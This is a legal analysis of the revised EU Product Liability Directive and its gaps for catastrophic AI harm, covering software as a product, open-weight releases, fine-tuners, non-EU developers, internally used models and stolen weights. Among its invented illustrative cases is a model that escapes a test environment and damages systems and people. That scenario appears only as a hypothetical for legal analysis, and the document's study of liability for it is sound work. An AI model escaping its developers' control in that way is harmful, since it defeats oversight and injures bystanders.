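# Limits of the revised EU Product Liability Directive for catastrophic AI harm

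## What the Directive does and what catastrophic AI harm means here

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a person who suffers certain kinds of damage from a defective product claim compensation from the company that made it, without showing that the company was careless. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Directive on 23 October 2024. It replaces Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

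Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. A company that sells an AI model therefore has roughly the same liability that makers of cars and kettles have had since the 1980s. Much of the press coverage has dealt with small accidents. For example, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told readers of a German Apple news site that consumers could now claim for lost data. The lawmakers also had everyday accidents in mind. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) opens with recitals, explanatory notes that are not binding by themselves but guide the courts, and their examples include smart fridges, televisions, smoke alarms and an exploding glass bottle. The same rules would govern claims after an AI disaster that killed thousands of people or cut off a country's electricity.

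### Liability without fault

Most claims for accidental harm in Europe rest on fault. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to act as a reasonably careful person would have. The trial is about the defendant's conduct, so the court looks at which tests the company ran, what it knew, and what its competitors were doing at the time.

Liability without fault drops that question. The court examines the product, and a company that took every sensible precaution still pays if the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. Suppose a developer tests a medical AI system for a year with the best available methods, and a flaw slips through that leads the system to recommend a lethal dose. In a negligence case the year of testing is a good defence, perhaps a complete one. Under the Directive it is mostly beside the point. ("Mostly", because a manufacturer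 can still escape by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science.)

In recital 2, the lawmakers call liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. The usual reasoning is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents through its prices and insurance, while a victim cannot.

The Directive does not make a company liable for everything its product does. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it cuts someone. The claimant still has to prove that something was wrong with the product, so much of the difficulty of showing carelessness in negligence law becomes the difficulty of showing a defect. The Directive adds to victims' other routes to compensation, since Article 2(4) preserves any fault-based or contractual claims they have under national law.

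### The links in a claim

A claim under the Directive is a chain, and it fails if any one link fails.

1. There must be a product. Article 4(1) covers all movable things and expressly includes software, electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files (the templates that drive a 3D printer, for instance).
2. There must be a liable company. Article 8 starts with the manufacturer. Where the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable as well. If neither exists in the Union, liability extends to the firm that handles storage and dispatch.
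3. The product must have a defect, as Article 7 defines it.
4. A human being must have suffered a kind of damage that Article 6 lists: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage; damage to property, with exceptions such as property that the owner uses only for work; or the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.
5. The defect must have caused the damage.
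6. The company must have no defence under Article 11.
7. The victim must sue in time. Article 16 allows three years from the day the victim knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Under Article 17 the right itself ends 10 years after the product was first marketed or used, or 25 years where an injury is slow to emerge.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The company has to prove any defence it relies on.

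Several of these links depend on words with special meanings. Article 4(10) defines a *manufacturer* as anyone who develops or produces a product, even for their own use, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Recital 13 says that the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, should be treated as a manufacturer.

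*Placing on the market* means the first supply of a product on the Union market, in the course of a commercial activity, for distribution, consumption or use (Article 4(7) and (8)). The supply can be paid or free, so a free chatbot that a company offers to European users as part of its business has been placed on the market.

*Putting into service* means the first commercial use in the Union of a product that nobody has placed on the market before (Article 4(9)). Lifts, machinery and medical devices can be put into service this way (Recital 26). The two definitions matter because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (Article 11(1)(a)).

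Unlike the maker of a kettle, a software maker often keeps control of its product after selling it, so the Directive includes the concept of the *manufacturer's control* (Article 4(5)). This control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else, and it also covers changes and added components that the manufacturer authorises. Ordinarily, a company can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update necessary for safety, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control.

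A product legally becomes a new one after a *substantial modification*. Product safety law determines which changes count as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk.

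That leaves *defect*. Under Article 7 a product is defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or the safety that Union or national law requires. On this wording either shortfall is enough. The expectation in question is that of the public at large, according to recital 30, so neither an unusually trusting victim nor an unusually wary one changes the standard. A court has to weigh all the circumstances, among them:

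- the product's design and instructions
- the use that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee
- any ability of the product to go on learning after its release
- the effect of other products likely to be connected to it
- mandatory safety and cybersecurity requirements
- any recall

A manufacturer cannot avoid liability for a dangerous product by listing every conceivable side effect in the manual (recital 31). A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later (Article 7(3)).

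How much safety the public may expect from a general-purpose AI model is an open question. No court has applied the new test to one, because the Directive covers no products before 9 December 2026.

### What changed from the 1985 Directive

The 1985 Directive worked well enough for physical products such as exploding bottles, but lawyers disputed for years whether software was a "product" at all. Recital 3 of the revised Directive gives two main reasons for the revision. First, new technologies (including AI), new business models and global supply chains had made the meaning of "product" uncertain. Second, injured people had trouble getting compensation, partly because the old law restricted claims and partly because technical complexity made it hard to gather evidence.

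The Directive now explicitly treats software as a product, whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as a subscription service (recital 13). The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but the Directive makes it lighter. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible (Article 9). In certain situations, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, unless the company disproves them (Article 10). These include cases where the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires, and cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult but the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The 1985 Directive had no counterpart to either the disclosure rule or the presumptions, according to the correlation table at the end of the new law.

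The Directive also changes the rules on compensation. National law may no longer cap what a liable company pays (recital 56). Claimants can now seek compensation for damage to data, and the 500-euro deductible for property damage has been removed, as Januschewsky (2026) told small software firms in Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, recorded renewed calls to fill the gap.

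### National laws and the December deadline

A directive sets a result that the laws of the EU's 27 Member States must achieve. Each state then passes or amends its own statute, a step called transposition. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, stress that the Directive takes effect through these national laws and not directly. A victim in Munich, for example, will sue under the German product liability act. Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or milder than the Directive, except where the Directive itself leaves a choice, as it does on compensation for pain and suffering and on the defence for undiscoverable defects.

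Member states must transpose the Directive by 9 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", and summaries such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) still give that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the change to "after 8 December", so that the new rules also cover products first sold on the 9th. The correction appeared in the Union's Official Journal in May 2026.

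Most governments were slow to transpose the Directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found in August that three states had finished. Hungary's parliament acted in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Twelve more states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly visible progress.

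Germany has since also transposed the Directive. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed the new act on 8 October and it appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. This brings the total to at least four of the 27 member states in the last days before the deadline. The number may be somewhat higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were also expected to vote in the autumn.

Others will be late. Austria's justice ministry took comments on its draft until 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Sweden chose to start late. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a committee backed an act that would apply from 1 January 2027.

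When states miss such deadlines, the European Commission typically sends a letter of formal notice and gives them two months to respond. It can then issue a reasoned opinion and finally take the state to the Court of Justice of the European Union. This does little for a victim in the meantime, because under that court's settled case law a directive alone creates no duties for a private company. Until the state adopts the new rules, the claim would rest on the old national statute, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows. An accident that crossed a border early in 2027 could fall under the new law in one country and the old law in the other.

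### Three kinds of large harm, and four invented cases

The Directive has no separate category for catastrophes. It gives individual people a right to compensation for their own losses, so if a disaster killed ten thousand people, each death would give rise to its own claims. The only type of disaster it singles out is the nuclear accident, which Article 2(3) leaves to international conventions where those conventions cover the damage. There is no such provision for AI, so compensation for a victim of an AI disaster depends heavily on the kind of harm it caused.

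Mass injury means that an event kills or injures a great many people. Each victim is an identifiable person with medical records and a specific harm.

Economic disruption is the loss that follows when a service many people depend on, such as electricity, payments or transport, stops working. Shops lose sales, workers lose wages, and food spoils. Total losses can be very large even when most of those affected suffer no injury or property damage.

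Diffuse harm to society damages something people share, such as the reliability of public information or trust in elections and courts. Everyone may be worse off, but hardly anyone can show an individual loss.

Real disasters would mix these. A long power cut costs billions and also kills patients who depend on ventilators at home.

The following four cases are invented, and their figures are round numbers for illustration, not forecasts.

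- In the attack case, a person misuses a commercially sold AI model to carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people in the EU and injures 50,000.
- In the outage case, a commercially sold AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using other software) halts power and payments for four days. Two hundred people die, and other losses come to 20 billion euros.
- In the slow-harm case, widely used models degrade public information and trust over a period of years. Nobody suffers a medically recognised injury.
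- In the escaped-model case, a company is using a model only internally, without supplying it to anyone else. The model gets out of a test environment and damages systems and people in the EU. This is the least far-fetched of the four: by October 2026, as Jahangir reported, recent incidents with AI agents had already intensified the dispute over who answers for harm during testing, before any commercial release.

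## When an AI model is a product and who is liable for it

Before arguing that an AI model was defective, a victim in the attack case or the outage case has to show that the model was a product and identify a company that is liable for it. Both steps used to be hard for software. The 1985 Directive covered "all movables" and electricity. For a long time, most commentators argued that this included software sold on a floppy disk or CD, because the disk is a movable thing even if the code is intangible. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, thinks this argument never worked, and it no longer helped once people downloaded their programs.

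Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) ended the dispute by listing software as a product, however customers receive it. Wagner reads the rule as covering even a program that stays on the manufacturer's machines and only processes data users send in. Most people use large AI models this way, so a commercially sold model is ordinarily a product. The remaining disputes concern borderline cases, some of which matter more for a very capable model than for ordinary software.

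### Software or a service

The Directive covers software supplied "as a service" but not "services as such" (recital 17), and it does not define the line between them. A lawyer who drafts a brief with an AI model is providing a legal service, while a person who writes a letter at home with the same model is using a product.

The most detailed attempt to draw the line is the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). The institute is a non-profit research body in Vienna whose earlier drafts, by its own account, helped shape the Directive. It proposes asking who uses the software under their own authority, much as one would distinguish the buyer of a car from the passenger in a taxi. Four criteria help to answer that:

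- who decides to use this particular software for the purpose, and not some other means
- who determines when, how often and in what circumstances it runs
- who enters the prompts, commands or other data
- who has the main job of overseeing and checking the output

On this test, software is a product if it is mainly the customer who chooses it, starts it, supplies the input and first sees the output, and a service if it is mainly the provider. A consumer chatbot is a product because its users do all of these things. The European Law Institute treats a companion chatbot that urges a lonely user towards suicide as a clear case.

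The same software can be a product in a claim against one company and part of a service in a claim against another. Suppose a hospital uses a cancer-detection system that it bought from a developer, and the system misses a tumour. In the institute's analysis, the patient's family can treat the system as the developer's product, while the hospital's reading of the scan remains a medical service. The outage case would work in the same way. If a grid operator bought the AI agent, people who lost power could treat the agent as its developer's product, but they could not sue the operator under the Directive merely for using it. (The European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of AI systems in 2020. The Commission chose to update the liability of manufacturers instead, as Wagner recounts.)

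The four criteria are somewhat harder to apply to agents, because they assume that someone starts the system and checks the result. An agent that works for days decides when to act and writes many of its own instructions, and perhaps nobody checks its work. The grid operator still chose the agent and set its task, which is probably enough to make the agent a product. If the AI company had instead contracted to balance the grid itself, with its own staff monitoring its own model, most of the criteria would point to the company, and the arrangement would look like a service. A developer could therefore try to limit its liability by writing its contracts so that it provides a service.

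That would not necessarily defeat a claim. The European Law Institute describes three ways to bring a claim under the Directive. First, the offering may itself be software on the market. Second, if the offering is a service, the claim can rest on a defect in the tools the provider used. A provider that built a defective tool for its own use may be liable as its manufacturer, if courts extend the Court of Justice's *Veedfald* ruling to software. Third, the app through which customers reach the service is plainly software. If the app cannot perform one of its functions without the service, the service may count as a "related service" under Article 4(3), and so as a component of the app. A dangerous service would then make the app defective.

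The institute wonders whether this last construction is too far-fetched, and it presents the whole scheme as tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

### Whether a harmful answer is only information

Recital 13 also excludes information from what counts as a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The Council added this exclusion during the negotiations, and CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, urged lawmakers to keep it.

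The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) settled whether a newspaper that prints incorrect health advice is a defective product. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher under Austria's product liability act, lost twice, and appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

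The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. It reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper merely its medium. Only a product's inherent characteristics can make it defective, and the advice was not one of the newspaper's because it concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The Court left open claims on other grounds, such as fault. The case note *Product Liability for Information products?* accepts the result but not all of the arguments.

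If the model in the attack case gave the attacker working instructions for a weapon, the developer would argue that its model produced text. It would say that neither the author nor the printer of a manual containing the same instructions would be strictly liable, and that the result should not change because the words appeared on a screen. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to try this defence.

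Feng concludes in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that the outputs of generative AI are not products, because the Directive deals with defects in the product itself. However, the article is about copyright and personality rights, which Article 6 does not cover. Wagner would exclude from the Directive a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms, as he would a medical e-book.

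The claimants' best reply is that the model is the product and its output is evidence of how it behaves, so the output need not itself be a product. Advice about horseradish had nothing to do with how a newspaper works, whereas a chatbot is meant to produce answers. Recital 32 supports this argument because it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

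The European Law Institute works the distinction out with three variations on the horseradish remedy, all set on a social media platform that runs its own AI system:

- The system displays an old post, unaltered, in which a user typed "hours" for "minutes". This is information, as in the newspaper.
- The system writes a remedy itself from several sources and gets the time wrong. The harm comes from the software's own function, so the exclusion does not apply.
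- The system picks out the one post with the wrong time, although many correct ones exist, because its training taught it to prefer the longest treatment. It wrote nothing, but its selection was faulty, and the exclusion again does not apply.

The claimants seem to have the better argument here, at least where the model composes the answer. In the attack case, they would complain that the model's safeguards failed, which is a complaint about software. They would not claim that the text was wrong, since the instructions worked. The developer's position is stronger if the model searched the web and returned a published document word for word, since that is closer to the first variation. Some uncertainty remains even for composed answers. The European Law Institute counts an app that assesses photographs of skin for melanoma as a product, which is hard to reconcile with Wagner's view of the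 mushroom app, unless he has in mind a field guide in app form.

The exclusion matters most in the slow-harm case, where much of the damage may come from systems that pass on what other people wrote. It hardly matters in the outage case, because an agent that shuts down a substation does more than provide information.

The Directive's exclusion of "mere source code" is unclear, since all software runs on source code. Wagner argues that the exclusion cannot apply once a company distributes software, including its code, to the public, and would limit it to what the Commission's original proposal called "pure information". The Directive does not mention a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. A developer could argue that a file of weights is only data until somebody runs it. On Wagner's reading, that argument should fail if the developer publishes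 the weights for people to run, but no court has decided the point.

### When an open-weight release is commercial

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The exclusion depends mostly on that last condition. As Wagner puts it, the privilege belongs to a group of people, such as volunteers who write code in their spare time, rather than to a type of software.

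Recital 14 covers the easy cases. Putting software on an open repository does not count as marketing it unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations are in principle outside the Directive. The Directive applies to suppliers that charge for software, and to those that take personal data in exchange for it unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

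Recital 14 does not address the hard case of a company that gives its weights away, asks for no data, and earns its money from a paid version on its own servers. The company would stress that it took neither money nor data for the weights, and that lawmakers wanted to avoid hampering research. A claimant would point to recital 26, under which even free products in a sponsoring campaign have "an economic or business character". The claimant's argument is good, because a free release that advertises a paid service looks much the same. It is stronger still if the licence forbids certain uses or users, because recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software that anyone may run, change and pass on.

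When a release really is non-commercial, a manufacturer that builds the model into a commercial product is still liable for the model's defects under recital 15, but the original developer is not. People harmed by a commercial medical assistant built on a university's model could therefore sue the assistant's manufacturer. An attacker, however, could download the university's weights and run them on a private computer without using any company's product, and victims would then have no one to sue under the Directive.

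### Developers, builders and modifiers

Both a model's developer and a company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own name count as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warned French businesses in October that such sellers will be liable for injuries even if they are not at fault, though not for lost money.

Many products contain a model that another company made. A company that builds a medical assistant on such a model, for example, is the manufacturer of the whole assistant and is liable for defects in any component it integrated or allowed others to integrate, including the model. The model's developer is also liable under Article 8(1)(b) if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. The distinction between software and services is unimportant for components, because related services also count as components.

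Article 11(1)(f) gives a component maker its own defence if it proves that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. Suppose that in the outage case a software firm built the agent on another company's model and removed a step in which a human confirmed dangerous commands. The defect would then lie in the agent's design, and the model's developer would have a decent defence. If instead the model failed to stop after a clear command, the model itself was probably defective, and both companies would be liable.

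*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, with different companies holding rights in each. It proposes a register that would allow liability for a failure to fall on whoever controls the layer that failed. Under the Directive, victims who sue the manufacturer of the finished product do not have to work out which layer failed, but the companies will care a great deal about this when they divide the compensation costs among themselves.

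Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, is the obvious AI example. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals and sells the result seems to be the kind of company the rule should cover.

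Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may not count as a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The Directive's fallback test for a substantial modification excludes changes that the original manufacturer foresaw, and careful developers of open-weight models foresee that people will remove the safeguards. Read literally, the more thorough the developer's risk assessment, the less likely the modifier is to count as a manufacturer. Recital 39 describes the test without this condition, and Wagner would treat any change that affects the safety of at least part of the product as substantial, which seems the more sensible reading. A firm that sells the altered model under its own name may be a manufacturer on that ground alone.

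A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect (Article 11(1)(g)). This is fairly easy with a car, where new brakes have little to do with the airbag. Fine-tuning an AI model can change how it behaves well beyond the intended task, so a modifier would struggle to show that any part was unaffected.

The original developer, meanwhile, stays liable for defects that its model already had. It also answers for defects that come from modifications it authorised, and fine-tuning through the developer's own platform is an easy example. Bertuzzi notes that a developer that blames someone else's modification has to prove that it happened outside its control, and that a model still receiving the developer's updates is within it. Whether a licence that lets the whole world modify a model amounts to authorisation is unsettled.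 (A substantial modification also restarts the expiry period for claims.)

### Developers outside the Union

Most leading AI developers are based outside the EU. They are still liable as manufacturers, but a victim may not want to pursue a company in California or Beijing. Article 8(1)(c) therefore adds defendants inside the EU, who can be liable even if they did nothing wrong and could not have inspected the product. Wagner explains their liability purely as a matter of enforcement.

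The *importer* is whoever places a product from a third country on the Union market. This concept fits physical goods better than software, because there may be no importer when an American developer sells access directly to a customer in Lyon. Fulfilment service providers are next in line for liability, but they must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, so a data centre is unlikely to qualify.

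A victim has a stronger claim against a European company that resells the model. Ordinarily, a distributor is liable only if the victim asks it to name either its own supplier or a liable company in the Union, and it fails to do so within a month. Wagner argues that naming a supplier outside the Union should not be enough, and that a distributor with such a supplier may itself be the importer. An online marketplace is similarly liable if an average consumer would believe that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

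This leaves the *authorised representative*, who may matter most. The AI Act requires developers outside the Union to appoint a representative within it before they market a general-purpose model there, and has a parallel rule for high-risk AI systems. Article 4(11) of the Directive defines an authorised representative as a person established in the Union who holds a manufacturer's written mandate to act for it "in relation to specified tasks". An AI Act representative fits every part of that definition. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty unless the model poses systemic risk, so the duty should also cover the most powerful open-weight models.

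A representative under the AI Act is very probably liable under Article 8 for the damage that the developer's defective model causes. It might object that its mandate covers only paperwork and contact with regulators, but this is unlikely to succeed. Recital 37 refers to representatives appointed for specified tasks under Union legislation and mentions product safety law only as an example, and the tasks of such representatives have always been largely administrative. In the attack case, a small compliance firm could face claims for 10,000 deaths, though as Wagner points out, a domestic defendant is only useful to claimants to the extent that it can pay.

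The Directive also has a territorial gap. Wagner notes that it does not cover products that a company marketed elsewhere and a buyer then brought into the Union. If the attacker used a model that nobody had offered in the EU, European victims would have no claim under the Directive. If the developer sold the same model in Europe but the attacker bought access abroad, the victims could argue that the product was on the Union market, and the developer could argue that this particular supply was not.

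### How several companies share the liability

Several companies will often be liable for the same death. Under Article 12(1) they are liable *jointly and severally*, which means the claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them, but no more than that amount in total.

Suppose a court sets compensation for one death in the outage case at 300,000 euros, and both the firm that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model are liable. The family can demand the whole sum from the developer without proving which company contributed more. If the firm that built the agent goes bankrupt, the developer, not the family, bears that loss.

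The company that paid can then seek a contribution from the others under national law (Article 14). Under Article 12(2), however, a manufacturer that integrates software from a micro or small enterprise can agree in advance not to seek its money back from that enterprise. Such an agreement protects start-ups from ruinous claims by their larger customers and does not affect what victims can claim.

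In AI, the smaller firm is often the one building on a large developer's model, so the large developer has more bargaining power. Bertuzzi raised the possibility that large developers would write similar waivers into their licences. Article 12(2) does not support such waivers, because it covers only micro and small software makers, but the Directive does not expressly forbid them either. If national courts enforced them, a ten-person company could have to pay for a disaster that began in a large developer's model, with no right to recover any of the money from that developer.

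## Models used only inside the company that built them

AI companies use some of their models internally before selling them, and never sell others. The Directive probably covers an unsold model that a company uses for its own business inside the Union, but not one that it uses only abroad, even if all the victims are European. The text therefore does not support the common claim that unsold models are always exempt because product liability starts when a product goes on the market.

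### Own use and putting into service

Under Article 4(10)(c), anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use" is a manufacturer. An AI company that trains a model for its own engineers meets this definition even if it has no customers.

Building a model does not by itself make a company liable under the Directive, because Article 2(1) limits the Directive to products placed on the market or put into service. Under Article 4(9), a product that has not been marketed is put into service when it is first used commercially in the Union. Suppose a factory builds a metal press for its own workshop and puts it into service by running it for business. If the press is defective and throws out a bolt that injures a delivery driver, the driver can claim against the factory as the manufacturer of the press.

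To use the exemption in Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer must prove that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An AI company that shows it never sold a model must therefore also show that it never used the model commercially in the Union. This burden helps victims, because the company holds the records of who used the model, where and for what.

The rule on own use appears deliberate. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces the articles of the Commission's original proposal, which already included own-use manufacturers and the same definition of putting into service. The European Parliament and Council rewrote several neighbouring definitions but kept that one, and they gave own-use manufacturers a separate point in the list. The final text also omits the 1985 Directive's defence for a producer who had made the product neither for sale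 nor in the course of business. The words "in the course of a commercial activity" now cover that issue.

An AI company's everyday internal use of its models should meet that condition, because engineers who use an unreleased model to write the company's software or plan experiments for its next model are doing the company's business. The European Law Institute reads the lifts, machinery and medical devices in recital 26 as examples of products that may cause harm even though the manufacturer only uses them internally.

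### A hospital's own product

The main precedent concerns Henning Veedfald, who was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark on 21 November 1990. Staff flushed the kidney with a fluid to prepare it for the transplant. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same local authority owned both hospitals.

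The authority denied liability. It argued that it had never put the fluid "into circulation", as the 1985 Directive required, because the fluid had stayed within its control. It also argued that it had no economic purpose, because taxes paid for both hospitals.

In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It reasoned that courts must interpret a producer's exemptions from liability strictly, and held that the producer's sphere of control is not decisive when the person the product is intended for has to enter that sphere, as a patient does. Whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it made no difference. The work was still a business activity despite its public funding, because it was not charity and the authority had conceded that a private hospital would have been liable.

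According to the European Law Institute, the new Directive wrote this result into law through its definitions of putting into service and of manufacturers that make products for their own use. The institute contrasts it with *Dutrueux*, a 2011 case in which a hospital was not liable as a producer for a defective heated mattress it used during surgery, because another company had made the mattress. The same distinction would apply to AI, so a bank would be the manufacturer of a model it trained itself but not of another developer's model that it runs internally.

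It is uncertain whether the Court would extend *Veedfald* to software. An algorithm that ranks posts on a social media platform is harder to separate from the platform's service than a bottle of fluid is from an operation. The European Law Institute warns that the Court might not follow *Veedfald* for such software, because following it could erase the line between products and services. This worry applies mainly to models that work behind a service for customers. If a model escapes and damages a stranger's computer, the company was not providing the stranger with a service that the software could be part of.

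### The case for a narrower reading

Veedfald, however, was a patient, and the hospital made its fluid for patients who came there for treatment, whereas strangers whose computers are attacked by a lab's model have not gone to the lab for anything. A developer could argue that a manufacturer's own use of its product counts only when it uses the product on customers, patients or other people who come to it.

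A second passage in the judgment also helps developers. The Court said the old exemption could cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before the manufacturing process is complete. An AI model's escape from a test is contrary to the developer's intention.

The recitals also give this reading some support. Recital 50 describes putting into service as normally the moment when a product leaves the manufacturer's control, and recital 26 refers to a "mode of supply". Both rest on the idea that strict liability suits a manufacturer that finishes a product and then hands it over. The European Law Institute gives the same rationale for products on the market, saying that the gap between release and use lets the manufacturer remove defects in advance. A company still working with its own model has no such gap.

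These arguments are serious, but they probably fail for a model in regular business use. Article 4(9) is about use and does not mention supply or customers. Article 5 gives a claim to any natural person who suffers damage, and product liability has always protected bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes. It would be odd if the pedestrian could claim when the carmaker had sold the car but not when its own staff were driving it for work.

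The passage about the producer's intention also helps developers less than it first appears to. It interprets "put into circulation", a phrase the new Directive replaced, and it concerns how a product comes into use. If a company has deliberately used a model for two months, its first use was intentional, whatever happened later.

A developer can still argue that Article 4(10)(c) serves a purpose under the narrower reading, because it would cover cases like Veedfald's. No court has decided this question for software.

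### Use outside the Union

The words "in the Union" leave a much clearer gap. If a company runs a model on servers in Texas for staff in California, and has never marketed it in Europe, it has not put the model into service under Article 4(9). This is true even if the model shuts down a hospital in Lisbon, because the definition depends on where the company uses the product, not where the harm occurs.

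Victims might reply that the model was in use in the Union once it was running on a hacked server in Frankfurt. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the developer was not using the model there for any commercial purpose and could cite *Veedfald* on unintended uses.

The Directive's application is less clear when people in the Union use a model that runs elsewhere. Suppose an engineer in the company's Dublin office gives tasks to an unreleased model on American servers. The developer would argue that the software runs in the United States and only its output reaches Ireland. But the engineer chooses the model, starts it, writes the instructions and checks the results, and the European Law Institute uses those four criteria to identify the user of marketed software. A customer in Lyon who reaches the same servers through a paid account is using a product on the Union market, so it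 would be strange to treat the engineer's use as taking place outside the Union. The Dublin office has therefore probably put the model into service.

If so, on a literal reading of Article 11(1)(a), the Dublin engineer's work would open the way to claims even if the model later escaped from a laboratory in California. The provision depends on whether the manufacturer put *the product* into service, and it does not require the damage to come from that particular use.

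The developer would reply that each copy is a separate product, just as selling one car does not put the others in the factory yard on the market. On this view, the copy that escaped in California was not the product that served the Dublin office. But the comparison with cars fits software badly, because a company may run thousands of identical copies of a model and start or stop them by the minute. Treating the model as the product seems more natural. Even then, the parties may dispute whether the two versions are the same product, because the Dublin office may have used last month's model and the one that escaped may have been trained further.

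A company can avoid all this by denying its European staff access to unreleased models. Doing so would cost little and would not make the models safer.

### Training, testing and research

Article 4(9) also requires a "first use", and it is doubtful that training or testing counts as one. A model in training is still in production, like a car on the assembly line. *Veedfald* supports the developer here, because the Court gave an incomplete manufacturing process as an example of a situation outside the old rule.

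It is less clear whether testing a finished model counts as putting it into service. A carmaker that crashes a prototype into a wall has used it in some sense, but few people would say it has put the car into service. The AI Act defines putting into service partly as own use in the Union for the system's "intended purpose", which would exclude many tests. The Directive's definition omits those words, so a claimant could argue that any commercial use is enough, including tests. A developer could answer that recital 12 calls for definitions in line with product safety law, and that the purpose of a test is to find out whether the product is fit for use. The developer probably has the better argument if it has only tested the model.

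Companies may not separate testing from use. A lab may let its engineers work with a new model for a few weeks, partly to find faults and partly because the model is good at writing code. Once the engineers put that code into the company's products, the company has used the model commercially, and later testing does not undo this. The developer's argument is also weaker for a research model that the company never intends to release, because experiments are the model's purpose and no other use will follow.

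If an American developer gives a testing firm in Berlin access to an unreleased model, this may count as placing the model on the market, since Article 4(7) covers free supplies as well as sales. The developer would argue that an evaluator under contract is not a market. That seems right for a tester that only looks for faults, but the definition has no exception for evaluation.

Using a model for research outside any commercial activity does not count as putting it into service, so the Directive does not cover a university that trains a model to study how learning works and does not share it. Public funding alone does not make an activity non-commercial, as *Veedfald* shows, and recital 26 expressly includes products made for publicly financed services. A university hospital that runs its own diagnostic model on patients would therefore be covered. A commercial lab would struggle to present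 its research as non-commercial, since the results help it decide what to sell and with which safeguards.

### Stolen models

Under recital 49, a company should not be liable if it proves that someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the company's will. In *Veedfald*, the Court described this as the main purpose of the old exemption.

Suppose the attacker in the attack case had stolen the weights of an unreleased model that the company had used only in the United States. The company would have neither marketed the model nor put it into service, so the families of the 10,000 dead would have no claim against it under the Directive, however badly it had guarded the weights. Poor security might support a negligence claim under national law, which Article 2(4) leaves intact, but the families would have to prove that the company was careless.

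The result is less certain if the company was already selling the model in Europe. Recital 49 is about products that leave the manufacturing process, and a model on sale has already left it. Article 13(1) also provides that a third party's acts do not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability in the product. Victims could argue that the thief took a marketed product with weak protection. The developer would again argue that the stolen copy had never been on the market. The outcome would depend on whether the courts treat the model or the copy as the product.

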